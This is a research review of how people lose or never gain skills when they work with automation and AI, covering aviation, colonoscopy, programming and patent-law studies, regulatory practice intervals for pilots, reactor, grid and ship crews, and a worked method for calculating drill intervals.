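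The investigation shows that the pilot flew badly that day, but it doesn't show that the pilot's skill had declined, because nobody had measured this pilot's hand flying years earlier. Fatigue, surprise or weak training can also cause a poor approach. Accident reports also leave out the hand-flown approaches that went well. In 2008, a computer fault pitched an Airbus A330 nose-down in cruise, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Investigators praised their handling, but that case is equally weak evidence that automation leaves skill unharmed.

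Even when an accident clearly involves poor flying, it can be hard to say which skill failed. *Stirring the Pot* lists Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, among the accidents that revealed manual skills were inadequate from lack of practice. But the crew's airspeed readings had failed, much as the readings did in Casner's third test, so the crew's difficulty may have started with diagnosing the problem.

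In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes both events and concludes that the aviation evidence still doesn't isolate the effect of lost practice.

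Writers on AI nonetheless rely heavily on the aviation evidence. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call aviation the best-established template for deskilling, in which motor skills stay largely intact while diagnosis and situational awareness degrade. They cite Casner's study of 16 pilots as evidence. This pattern is a good hypothesis about other jobs, but to establish it, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly as their practice changes. Ebbatson proposed following pilots as they move from manual to automated aircraft, and Gan and Gan propose a similar study of people who check automated work.

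## Unaided performance of people who work with AI

People who work with AI may do badly without it because they have lost the skill (deskilling), never learned it (never-skilling), or stopped trying as hard because help is usually there. Suppose a radiologist whose software normally marks suspicious spots on X-rays misses a fracture on a day when the software is down. She may need a refresher, or the training she missed. Or she may still be able to find fractures but have got used to a quick glance, in which case a warning that the software is off might be enough. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed method that passes for competence.

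To show deskilling, researchers have to test people without AI before and after they spend time working with it, and compare them with similar people who worked without it over the same period. Otherwise a change in the work can look like lost skill. To show never-skilling, they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and then test everyone without it. They don't need an earlier test because beginners don't have the skill yet. To show reduced effort, they have to change only whether people expect help, for example by telling half of a group that software will check their X-rays. Effort should recover as soon as people know no help is coming, while a lost skill takes practice to restore.

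### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial of AI, so the tool switched on automatically for some days and off for others.

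The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

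The main objection is that the centers' work changed at the same time as they introduced AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked more quickly. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

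In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the rate before AI. That could mean that the doctors had become worse and the tool made up half of the difference. It could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, whether or not they were examined with AI.

The drop also varied a great deal between centers. These figures come from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues report:

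| Center | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Without Center 3, the overall rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Similarly, the five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent.

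Margondai and colleagues raise another objection that seems weaker. Two secondary measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, about the same proportion as the main measure. The count varies more from patient to patient, so the same drop is harder to detect. Advanced adenomas did stay level, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20 percent drop.

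Budzyń and colleagues answer some of the objections in their article. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so that change should have raised the detection rate. Doctors this experienced would also be unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. In the journal's December 2025 issue, Budzyń and colleagues replied to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

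However, a commentary called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats colonoscopy data from Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. Margondai and colleagues also describe a randomized trial by Ladabaum and colleagues in which this kind of AI didn't improve detection. Doctors would have less reason to depend on a tool that doesn't help them, although they might rely on it anyway.

Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers of breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved around less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the tool's marks may keep waiting when the tool is off, and might stop once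 someone points it out.

### Programmers learning with AI

The clearest evidence of never-skilling comes from a much shorter experiment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

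The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The standardized difference is 0.74. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

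The gap was largest in finding bugs. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio programs go wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
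| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as programmers without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. A fair comparison would assign people to each approach.

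The experiment provides no evidence about decay, because nobody knew Trio beforehand and the session took about an hour. It also doesn't show whether the gap lasts, since the AI users might catch up the first time they have to fix a Trio program alone. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee, which encouraged them to hand the work over to the AI. The quiz required no coding, so it tested declarative knowledge more than procedural skill.

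Staff who are tested without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people recruited through the first platform and assigned to work without AI still used it. After a stricter warning, about a quarter did. Shen and Tamkin had to change platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that worked unaided.

### Patent lawyers after three months

A trial with patent lawyers comes closer to the design needed to test for deskilling, because it randomly assigned working professionals and lasted for months. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, some of whom got an AI tool for drafting patents. The lawyers did test tasks with and without AI twice, three months apart, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

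In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports on a trial of an AI tool that 91 lawyers completed. Attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had the tool scored the work. Drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90 days.

On day 90, the lawyers also marked up a patent draft without AI. Those who had worked with the tool for three months did better than the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to the newsletter The Signal. Among senior lawyers, the advantage was 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years of experience, showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group.

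So the experienced lawyers apparently learned something from working with AI, or at least lost nothing on this task. Lawyers who get drafts from AI spend much of the day correcting them, so the tool may have given them practice in the very skill the test measured. The result is weaker evidence of how well the same lawyers could write a patent from a blank page, which they would have to do if the tool failed.

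The finding for juniors is much less certain. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors took the test without AI, 7 of them in the comparison group. With groups of 17 and 7, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a large loss or a large gain. The summary also reports that Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool, and employs six of the seven researchers.

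The juniors' drafts had improved the most with the tool, so an employer who saw only those drafts would have thought the juniors were learning fast. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns young professionals about this "illusion of competence".

### Students, call centers and programming contests

Several other studies have tested people after taking the AI away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. Students who used ordinary ChatGPT got 48 percent better grades on practice problems but 17 percent worse grades on exams without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not suffer. Since the students were learning new material, the lower exam grades are evidence of never-skilling.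 The tutor group's results suggest that people can avoid much of this harm if the tool doesn't give them the answer.

Law students did better still in an experiment that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Students who used AI to pull together legal materials were later better at applying the rules without it, though the researchers had expected the opposite. AI may have cleared up confusion about the rules while leaving the reasoning to the students.

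In some studies, working with AI neither builds nor erodes people's own skills. Shen and Tamkin describe work by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. The consultants had never learned data science, so they had no skill to lose.

An unplanned outage may be the most realistic test of a fallback skill, because workers have no time to prepare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-center staff whose AI assistant occasionally went down. According to Yao, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. But they had also gained experience at the job in the meantime, and speed is weak evidence of whether customers got the right answer.

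Yao's own study covers the longest period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in people's practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, people with stronger signs of AI use improved their site ratings less. Those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer points, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

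This evidence is weak. Someone who solves more problems at the first attempt may simply be good at programming. Also, nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so the ratings may include work done with AI.

Yao also looked at university students who reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where supervisors enforce a ban on AI. Among those who had started on Codeforces since AI tools appeared, a stronger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with slightly higher team scores, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.055). But the finalists had already passed qualifying rounds without AI, and most people who had let AI do their practice for them would have failed those rounds. We therefore can't infer from these results how AI affects an ordinary learner.

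Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They say AI might have a different effect because a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while AI can do both.

### Surveys of AI users

Much of the writing about AI and lost skills relies on surveys, which are poor evidence of skill loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers once. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to keep up their skills, and the abstract links seeing it as a collaborator to "long-term skill deterioration". But nobody tested how well the writers wrote, and a single survey can't show that their skills deteriorated. The paper notes that professionals may not know how much skill they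 have lost, much as individual Army reservists misjudged how much retraining they needed.

Repeating a questionnaire doesn't show what people can do without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The reported drop in accuracy from 95 to 48 percent is the difference between the easiest and the hardest problem, not a change over time. There was no comparison group, and participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the study shows only how they used AI and how confident they felt.

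Data from AI companies have a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only the work they do with AI. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups.

### How the losses compare with disuse

In the pooled studies of motor skills, people who went three months without practice lost about half a standard deviation of accuracy. The AI studies show no clear loss of that size in a skill people already had. The patent lawyers gained 0.32 standard deviations in three months. The programmers' gap of 0.74 is larger than the motor-skill loss, but it reflects a failure to learn a skill, so it can't be used to estimate a rate of decay.

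The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. This drop can't be expressed on the same scale because whether a doctor finds an adenoma depends heavily on whether the patient has one, and the study had too few procedures per doctor to measure individual skill reliably.

Disuse is also unlikely to explain the Polish result. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not counting the first 100 at each center, which is only 18 percent fewer than before the tool arrived. People who do a task nearly as often as before shouldn't forget it in three months. If the doctors did get worse, it was more likely because a new habit interfered with the old one, as interference theory predicts when people switch to a similar task.

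Decay rates from people who stopped practicing may be a poor guide to how well people who use AI every day perform without it. People who check AI's work closely still practice part of the skill, so they may lose it more slowly than someone on leave. But those who have learned to wait for the tool's answer may do worse without it almost at once.

### Scheduled work without AI

The obvious remedy is to switch the AI off now and then. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule "deliberate AI-off practice", either in routine work or on a simulator, and track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest regular sessions without AI for trainees. Both proposals are sensible, but neither letter reports a test of them. None of the studies above compared people who did different amounts of work without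 AI, so they can't show how much unaided practice is enough.

The Polish centers came close to such a schedule by accident, since doctors did almost half of the colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the doctors did lose skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it, and one AI-free day a month would probably not prevent it either. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, in which case the result is not evidence about AI-free practice.

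A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to work without AI on, say, none, a tenth or half of their working days. After six months, all the doctors would work without AI for three months while researchers compared their detection rates. Each group would need about 820 patients in those three months to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference like the Polish one. At the pace of the Polish centers before AI, the three groups would need about 12 centers in total. Detecting a three-point difference would require about 50 centers. Both center counts are on the low side, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information.

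## How often regulations require emergency skills to be practiced

To carry passengers, a private pilot in the United States must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days, according to *Recent flight experience* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. A rule like this, which makes a license or duty depend on recent practice, is called a currency rule. Pilots, reactor operators and ship crews have worked under such rules for decades, so the intervals are good evidence of what employers can schedule. They are much weaker evidence that people keep the skill, because real emergencies are so rare that an interval could be far too long for years before anyone noticed.

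### The rules in force

The reactor rules in the table come from eCFR's *Licenses*, and the airline rules come from eCFR's *Pilot qualification* and neighboring sections. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for grid operators, including *Operations Personnel Training* and *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, which covers restoring power after a blackout. SOLAS, the international treaty on safety at sea, covers ship crews.

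| People and skill | Interval | Tested, or only recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| US pilots with passengers: takeoffs and landings | 3 of each in 90 days | Recorded |
| US pilots flying in cloud: instrument approaches | 6 in 6 calendar months | Recorded; tested only after a long lapse |
| US airline pilots: takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft | 3 in 90 days | Recorded; tested after any lapse |
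| US airline captains: proficiency check | 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | Tested |
| US airline pilots: manual flying in abnormal conditions | 24 months | Must complete it satisfactorily in a simulator |
| US airline crews: emergency exits, extinguishers, oxygen | 24 months | Must perform some drills, may watch others |
| US airline crews: putting out a real fire | Once | Must perform it |
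| US reactor operators: time on shift | Five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts a quarter | Recorded |
| US reactor operators: operating test | Yearly | Tested on a sample of tasks |
| Grid operators: each essential task | At least once | Verified |
| Grid operators: emergency training on a simulator | None set | Recorded |
| Grid coordinators: restoring power | Yearly training, two drills a year | Recorded |
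| Ship crews: abandoning ship, fighting fire | Monthly | Recorded in the ship's log |
| Ship crews: emergency steering | 3 months | Recorded in the ship's log |
| Health staff: basic life support certificate | Usually 2 years | Tested at the end of the course |

### Attendance and performance

Nobody grades the private pilot's three landings, so poor landings count toward currency as much as good ones. The six instrument approaches are also ungraded, and the pilot only has to log them and doesn't have to fly them by hand. A pilot whose instrument currency has lapsed can restore it by practicing, and needs to pass a test only if the lapse has lasted more than six months. By then it may be about a year since the pilot's last approach.

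Airline captains must pass a proficiency check every year, but the Code of Federal Regulations allows other airline pilots to take simulator courses instead. If a pilot fails a maneuver during a check, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and let the pilot repeat it. This is a sensible way to keep pilots safe, but it means a pass can include relearning, so it is weaker evidence of retention than it seems.

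Under the airline rules on landings, pilots who let their currency lapse get a more useful refresher than those who keep it up. A pilot can stay current with three ordinary landings in good weather. One who misses the 90-day deadline must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing in the lowest permitted conditions.

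The eCFR requires crew members to perform some cabin emergency drills themselves and allows them to watch other drills without taking an active part. Every two years, they must operate the exits and each type of fire extinguisher, but they may watch someone else use the evacuation slide. In alternate years, pictures or a demonstration are enough.

Reactor operators have the most thorough tests of any group in the table. They must pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each requalification program, which lasts at most two years. The regulations also list 27 plant maneuvers and faults to practice. Operators must practice 12 of these every year, including startups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic system that controls the reactor's power. Senior operators get credit for directing someone else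 who does the work. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves, a plant can replace this list with its own program based on an analysis of the job.

The yearly test covers only a sample of what operators must know, which is hard to avoid with so many possible faults. An operator can pass without being tested on a particular emergency, so even a recent pass is not evidence that the operator could handle every fault on the list.

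The NERC standard requires grid companies to verify that each operator can do each essential task "at least once", and again within six months if the task changes. It doesn't require them to retest an operator on an unchanged task. As evidence of training, inspectors look for records of who attended, the course title and the date. An operator could therefore have complete records after ten years but have shown the ability to handle a rare emergency only in the first year.

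PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, objected to the emphasis on individual records. It wanted the industry to accredit whole training programs instead, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), which approved the current rules. Accreditation might well improve the courses, but only testing can show whether a particular operator still has the skill.

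### Where the intervals came from

The grid rules have the best-documented history. After a blackout hit the northeastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, NERC required all system operators to have at least five days of emergency training by June 30, 2004, and every year after that, according to the US-Canada task force's final report, published by the US Department of Energy. A later standard set the minimum at 32 hours every 12 months. The current standard, which FERC approved in 2014, has no minimum.

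In its petition to FERC, NERC argued that a fixed number of hours ignored differences between companies. Each company already had to analyze its operators' tasks and design training around them, and NERC said this analysis should determine the amount and frequency of emergency training. NERC also pointed out that companies would still have to provide continual training, because FERC had ruled in 2010 that any systematic program includes it. NERC filed the petition after three rounds of industry voting, with 75 percent approval in the third.

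The argument is partly reasonable, because skills decay at such different rates that 32 hours is bound to be too much for some operators and too little for others. But a company can fit the interval to the skill only if it knows how fast its operators lose the skill, and the standard doesn't require it to find out. NERC justified dropping the minimum on the grounds of consistency with the rest of the standard and cited no measurements of forgetting. FERC didn't discuss the 32 hours when it explained its approval.

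NERC did use data to decide whether its training rules should cover staff who support control-room software. Its analysts searched 208 grid disturbances for signs of human error or poor training. They found 44 possible cases, but human error or poor training had contributed to only 10. Six of those 10 involved a loss of control-room software, and the analysts attributed two of the six to a lack of training. NERC left the support staff out of the rules. With so few cases in two and a half years, nobody could tell from the accident record whether 32 hours of training a year works better than 16.

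Reactor operators once had to pass an exam run by the NRC during each six-year license. In 1993 the commission proposed dropping this requirement (NRC, 1994), and plants now normally give the tests themselves, though the NRC can still run them. The yearly interval remains, and the regulation includes no reason for it.

The aviation rules don't explain their intervals either. Nearly all the intervals in the table are a month, a quarter, half a year, or one or two years, which suggests that regulators chose them more for ease of scheduling and auditing than from measurements of skill decay. If they had used decay rates, the intervals for a landing and a memorized procedure would probably differ.

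Forgetting may not be the main reason for some drill requirements. Under SOLAS, a crew must hold drills within 24 hours of leaving port if more than a quarter of its members haven't taken part in drills on that ship in the past month. A sailor who did a fire drill on another ship last week still knows how to use a hose, but may not know where this ship keeps its hoses. Monthly drills also test whether the pumps and lifeboats work, so they could be worth holding even if crews never forgot their training.

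The two-year resuscitation certificate is the clearest case of an interval that doesn't follow the evidence. The American Heart Association issues these certificates, although it warns in its own guidelines that skills often decay within three months. Cost is a likely reason the interval has stayed so long, since sending every nurse on a full course four times a year would be very expensive.

### How the intervals compare with measured decay

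Regulations often allow a longer gap between practice sessions than the interval they state. A reactor operator who works the first five days of January and the last five days of June meets the requirement for both quarters, despite 171 days off shift in between. Instrument approaches flown on January 1 still count on July 31, because the rule covers the six calendar months before the month of the flight. A pilot can also make all three required landings in one afternoon and then make none for nearly three months.

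Monthly ship drills look cautious, because monthly practice gave the best results in the CPR trial that compared four frequencies, and many jobs in an abandon-ship drill, such as reaching the right boat in a lifejacket, are easier than good CPR. Launching the boat is harder, and crew members who just report to the right place each month don't practice it. SOLAS requires the crew to launch each lifeboat and maneuver it in the water only every three months.

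Ninety days is probably cautious for basic aircraft control, since people in the early tracking experiments kept that kind of skill for many months. It isn't enough to preserve harder kinds of manual flying, because landings, though easy to count, are poor practice for the fallback task. Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots averaged more than twice as many landings as the US rule requires, but they still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

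Time on shift has the same weakness, because quiet shifts provide no practice at handling a loss of coolant. An operator who works five quiet shifts a quarter does stay familiar with the plant and its current condition, which matters in an emergency. Operators who fall short of the required time must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they return. The requirement is 40 hours whether they have been away for four months or two years. Those hours need not include an emergency exercise, so emergency practice depends on the separate requalification program.

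The resuscitation certificate is valid for too long if it is meant to ensure that holders can give good CPR on any day. In the study of Jordanian nurses, most failed when tested a month after the course.

Two years also looks long for manual flying in abnormal conditions. The training includes flying by hand after the airspeed readings become unreliable, which pilots almost never get to practice on ordinary flights. Casner's pilots handled that failure badly, but they weren't tested at a known interval after this kind of training, so their results can't show whether one year would be much better than two. The one-time firefighting drill is harder to defend. Crew members operate an extinguisher every two years, but they fight a practice fire only once and may have to fight a real one 25 years later.

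The research on skill decay can't establish whether a yearly operating test is frequent enough for reactor operators, because most of it concerns beginners, while these operators have long training and keep practicing between tests. Plants could measure the decay themselves by recording each operator's first attempt at a fault, before any coaching, and the date the operator last practiced it. A few years of routine tests would then show how fast the skill fades. Airlines could do the same with their proficiency checks. The standard for grid operators sets no interval for simulator training, so there is none to evaluate.

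### Practice without automation or AI

As of late 2026, no regulator seems to have set an interval at which people must practice working without AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't require those people to practice doing the work unaided. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most of the financial firms it covers to test their plans for IT failures at least once a year. A bank could pass such a test by switching to a backup system, without anyone doing the work by hand.

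Older rules on automation come closer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a requirement for manual flying every two years that covers slow flight, departures, arrivals and the loss of reliable airspeed. Airlines can't substitute an ordinary proficiency check, where manual flying could easily be left out because the check covers many other things. In the emergency steering drill on ships, crew members steer from the steering gear compartment, as they would have to if the bridge controls failed.

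The closest model for an AI rule may be the one for pilots who fly with night vision goggles. They must have completed a set of tasks in the previous two calendar months to carry passengers, or in the previous four to fly without passengers. The tasks include three transitions from flying with the goggles to flying without them and back. Pilots therefore practice losing the aid, which is when someone who has come to rely on it is most likely to get into trouble. A hospital could copy this by switching off a diagnostic tool partway through a session and having the doctor continue without it.

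## Calculating a drill interval for a fallback skill

An employer can calculate a first drill interval from three things: how many people pass right after training, how fast they lose the skill, and how low the pass rate may fall before the next refresher. The answer is only a starting point, because the decay rate is usually a guess until the employer has tested its own staff. The method has seven steps:

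1. Name the task and its conditions. "Restart the pump by hand within 20 minutes, using the checklist in the cabinet" is specific enough to test, and "cope without the software" isn't.
2. Set the criterion from what the emergency requires.
3. Test everyone after training, and record their scores as well as who passed.
4. Estimate the decay from the employer's own retests or, failing that, from pooled studies.
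5. Choose the lowest acceptable pass rate, based on how many people will be on duty and how bad a failure would be.
6. Solve for the interval.
7. Test people at the end of the interval, before they practice, and correct the estimate.

### A worked example

This example is hypothetical, and nobody has tested the schedules it produces. Suppose 95 percent of a plant's operators pass a test of the manual start-up at the end of training. Suppose also that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a constant spread, and that they lose accuracy at the average rate in Tatel's pooled studies, which is 0.25 standard deviations immediately and another 0.08 each month.

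Let $z(P)$ be the number of standard deviations by which the average score must exceed the pass mark for a share $P$ of people to pass. It is 1.282 for 90 percent, 1.645 for 95 percent and 2.326 for 99 percent. If $P_0$ is the pass rate after training, the pass rate $P_m$ after $m$ months satisfies

$$z(P_m) = z(P_0) - 0.25 - 0.08m$$

After three months, the average score is 1.645 − 0.49 = 1.155 standard deviations above the pass mark, so about 88 percent of the operators would pass. About 82 percent would pass after six months, and about 68 percent after a year.

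To find the interval, put the lowest acceptable pass rate, $P_{\min}$, in place of $P_m$ and solve for $m$:

$$m = \frac{z(P_0) - z(P_{\min}) - 0.25}{0.08}$$

With a minimum of 90 percent, the interval is (1.645 − 1.282 − 0.25) / 0.08 = 1.4 months, or about six weeks. If the plant instead trains people until 99 percent pass, the interval grows to 9.9 months, so it needs about one drill a year instead of eight or nine.

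Drilling every twelve weeks instead of every six halves the number of drills and lowers the pass rate by only about two percentage points. The operators can lose 0.363 standard deviations, and the initial drop alone is 0.25. About 92 percent would pass the day after training, 90 percent after six weeks and 88 percent after twelve. A plant therefore shouldn't pay for a drill every six weeks unless it has a good reason for choosing 90 percent over 88.

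The ten-month figure may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people keep the benefit of extra training as well as they keep the rest of the skill. The howitzer crews who practiced until they had three correct runs lost their advantage over the other crews within four months.

Assuming a constant spread in scores may also make the estimated pass rate too high. If some operators forget much faster than others, the spread grows and more people fall below the pass mark. If the spread were 20 percent larger at six months, the pass rate would be about 78 percent instead of 82.

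### How much the answer moves

The table shows the same calculation for other decay rates, always with a minimum pass rate of 90 percent. The slow and fast averages use the ends of Tatel's 95 percent confidence intervals for both the initial drop and the monthly loss. The last two rows use tasks one standard deviation above or below the average line, and about a third of tasks lie even further from it.

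| Assumed decay | Loss after m months | Interval if 95% pass after training | Interval if 99% pass after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 + 0.08m | 6 weeks | 10 months |
| Slow average | 0.19 + 0.06m | 3 months | 14 months |
| Fast average | 0.31 + 0.10m | 2 weeks | 7 months |
| Real-world tasks only | 0.33 + 0.05m | 3 weeks | 14 months |
| A task people retain unusually well | −0.40 + 0.08m | 9.5 months | 18 months |
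| A task people retain unusually badly | 0.90 + 0.08m | None is short enough | 8 weeks |

For a plant where 95 percent pass after training, the answer ranges from "no interval is short enough" to more than nine months. Better pooled studies would help little, because most of this range comes from real differences between tasks. (The negative starting loss for well-retained tasks means that people seem to improve at first, probably because they relearn during the retest.)

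In the real-world row, the interval is shorter than the average at a 95 percent pass rate but longer at 99 percent. Real-world skills decline slowly after the initial drop, so a plant can wait much longer between drills if it trains people well enough that they still meet the standard after that drop.

A small plant can't measure its starting pass rate precisely either. If 19 of 20 operators pass, the true rate could be from about 75 to 99.9 percent. Scores are more informative than pass counts, but with 20 operators the average margin above the pass mark still has a standard error of about 0.34, equal to more than four months of decay.

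Repeating the test a month after training, with no warm-up and no practice in between, can reduce the uncertainty. The scores then already include any initial drop. If 95 percent pass this later test, the formula no longer needs the 0.25, and the pass rate takes another four and a half months to fall to 90 percent. This is also a reason to require two passes a month apart, as in the infant CPR study.

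### Correcting the interval

Suppose the plant tests its operators after six months and 70 percent pass instead of the predicted 82 percent. Their average is then 0.524 standard deviations above the pass mark, so they have lost 1.12 standard deviations. If 0.25 of that was the initial drop, they have been losing about 0.145 a month, and the drill interval that keeps at least 90 percent able to pass shrinks from six weeks to about three and a half.

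One bad round is weak evidence, though. Even if the true pass rate is still 82 percent, 14 or fewer people in a group of 20 will pass about one time in seven. Results from several rounds are more reliable, especially if the plant randomly assigns some people to be tested after three months and others after six. With two intervals, it can estimate the initial drop and the monthly loss separately. The plant should do this only while enough recently drilled staff are on duty to cover for those who have waited longer.

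American airlines can already adjust their training intervals in roughly this way under a voluntary program described in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017). An airline lists the maneuvers that crews are likely to get worse at through infrequent practice. Crews then fly these maneuvers in the simulator without a briefing, and an instructor grades the first attempt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) calls this a "First Look" and gives its purpose as finding declines in proficiency due partly to the time between training sessions.

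The results measure how well crews retain skills as a group. A crew that does badly is not penalized but must train until proficient before its main evaluation. At first, training sessions are no more than about 12 months apart, within a cycle of at most 24 months. The airline can extend the cycle to up to 36 months if its data show that crews keep their skills on the current schedule and it has good reason to expect no dangerous loss of skill on the longer one.

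A plant or hospital could copy most of this. But the FAA lets airlines warm crews up with other maneuvers before the first look, which may hide some of the skill loss. For a skill that people need without warning, the test should come before any warm-up.

### Teams and staggered drills

A pass rate of 90 percent may be too low when several people must succeed together. If three people must all do their part, and each independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the team succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent of the time. For the team to reach 90 percent, each person needs a success rate of 96.5 percent. Operators who start at 95 percent can't reach that however often they practice. Those who start at 99 percent need a refresher about every three months instead of every ten months.

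Team members' failures are probably not independent. If all three learned from the same poor course, they may forget the same step. Shared failures are concentrated in fewer teams, so the 73 percent is too low when everyone has to succeed. But when one competent person is enough, assuming independence overstates the chance of success. With independent failures, at least one of three people succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. If all three always fail together, that falls to 90 percent, the same as for one person.

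The calculation also leaves out coordination, so a team drill has to measure whether the team completes the task, not just whether each member passes.

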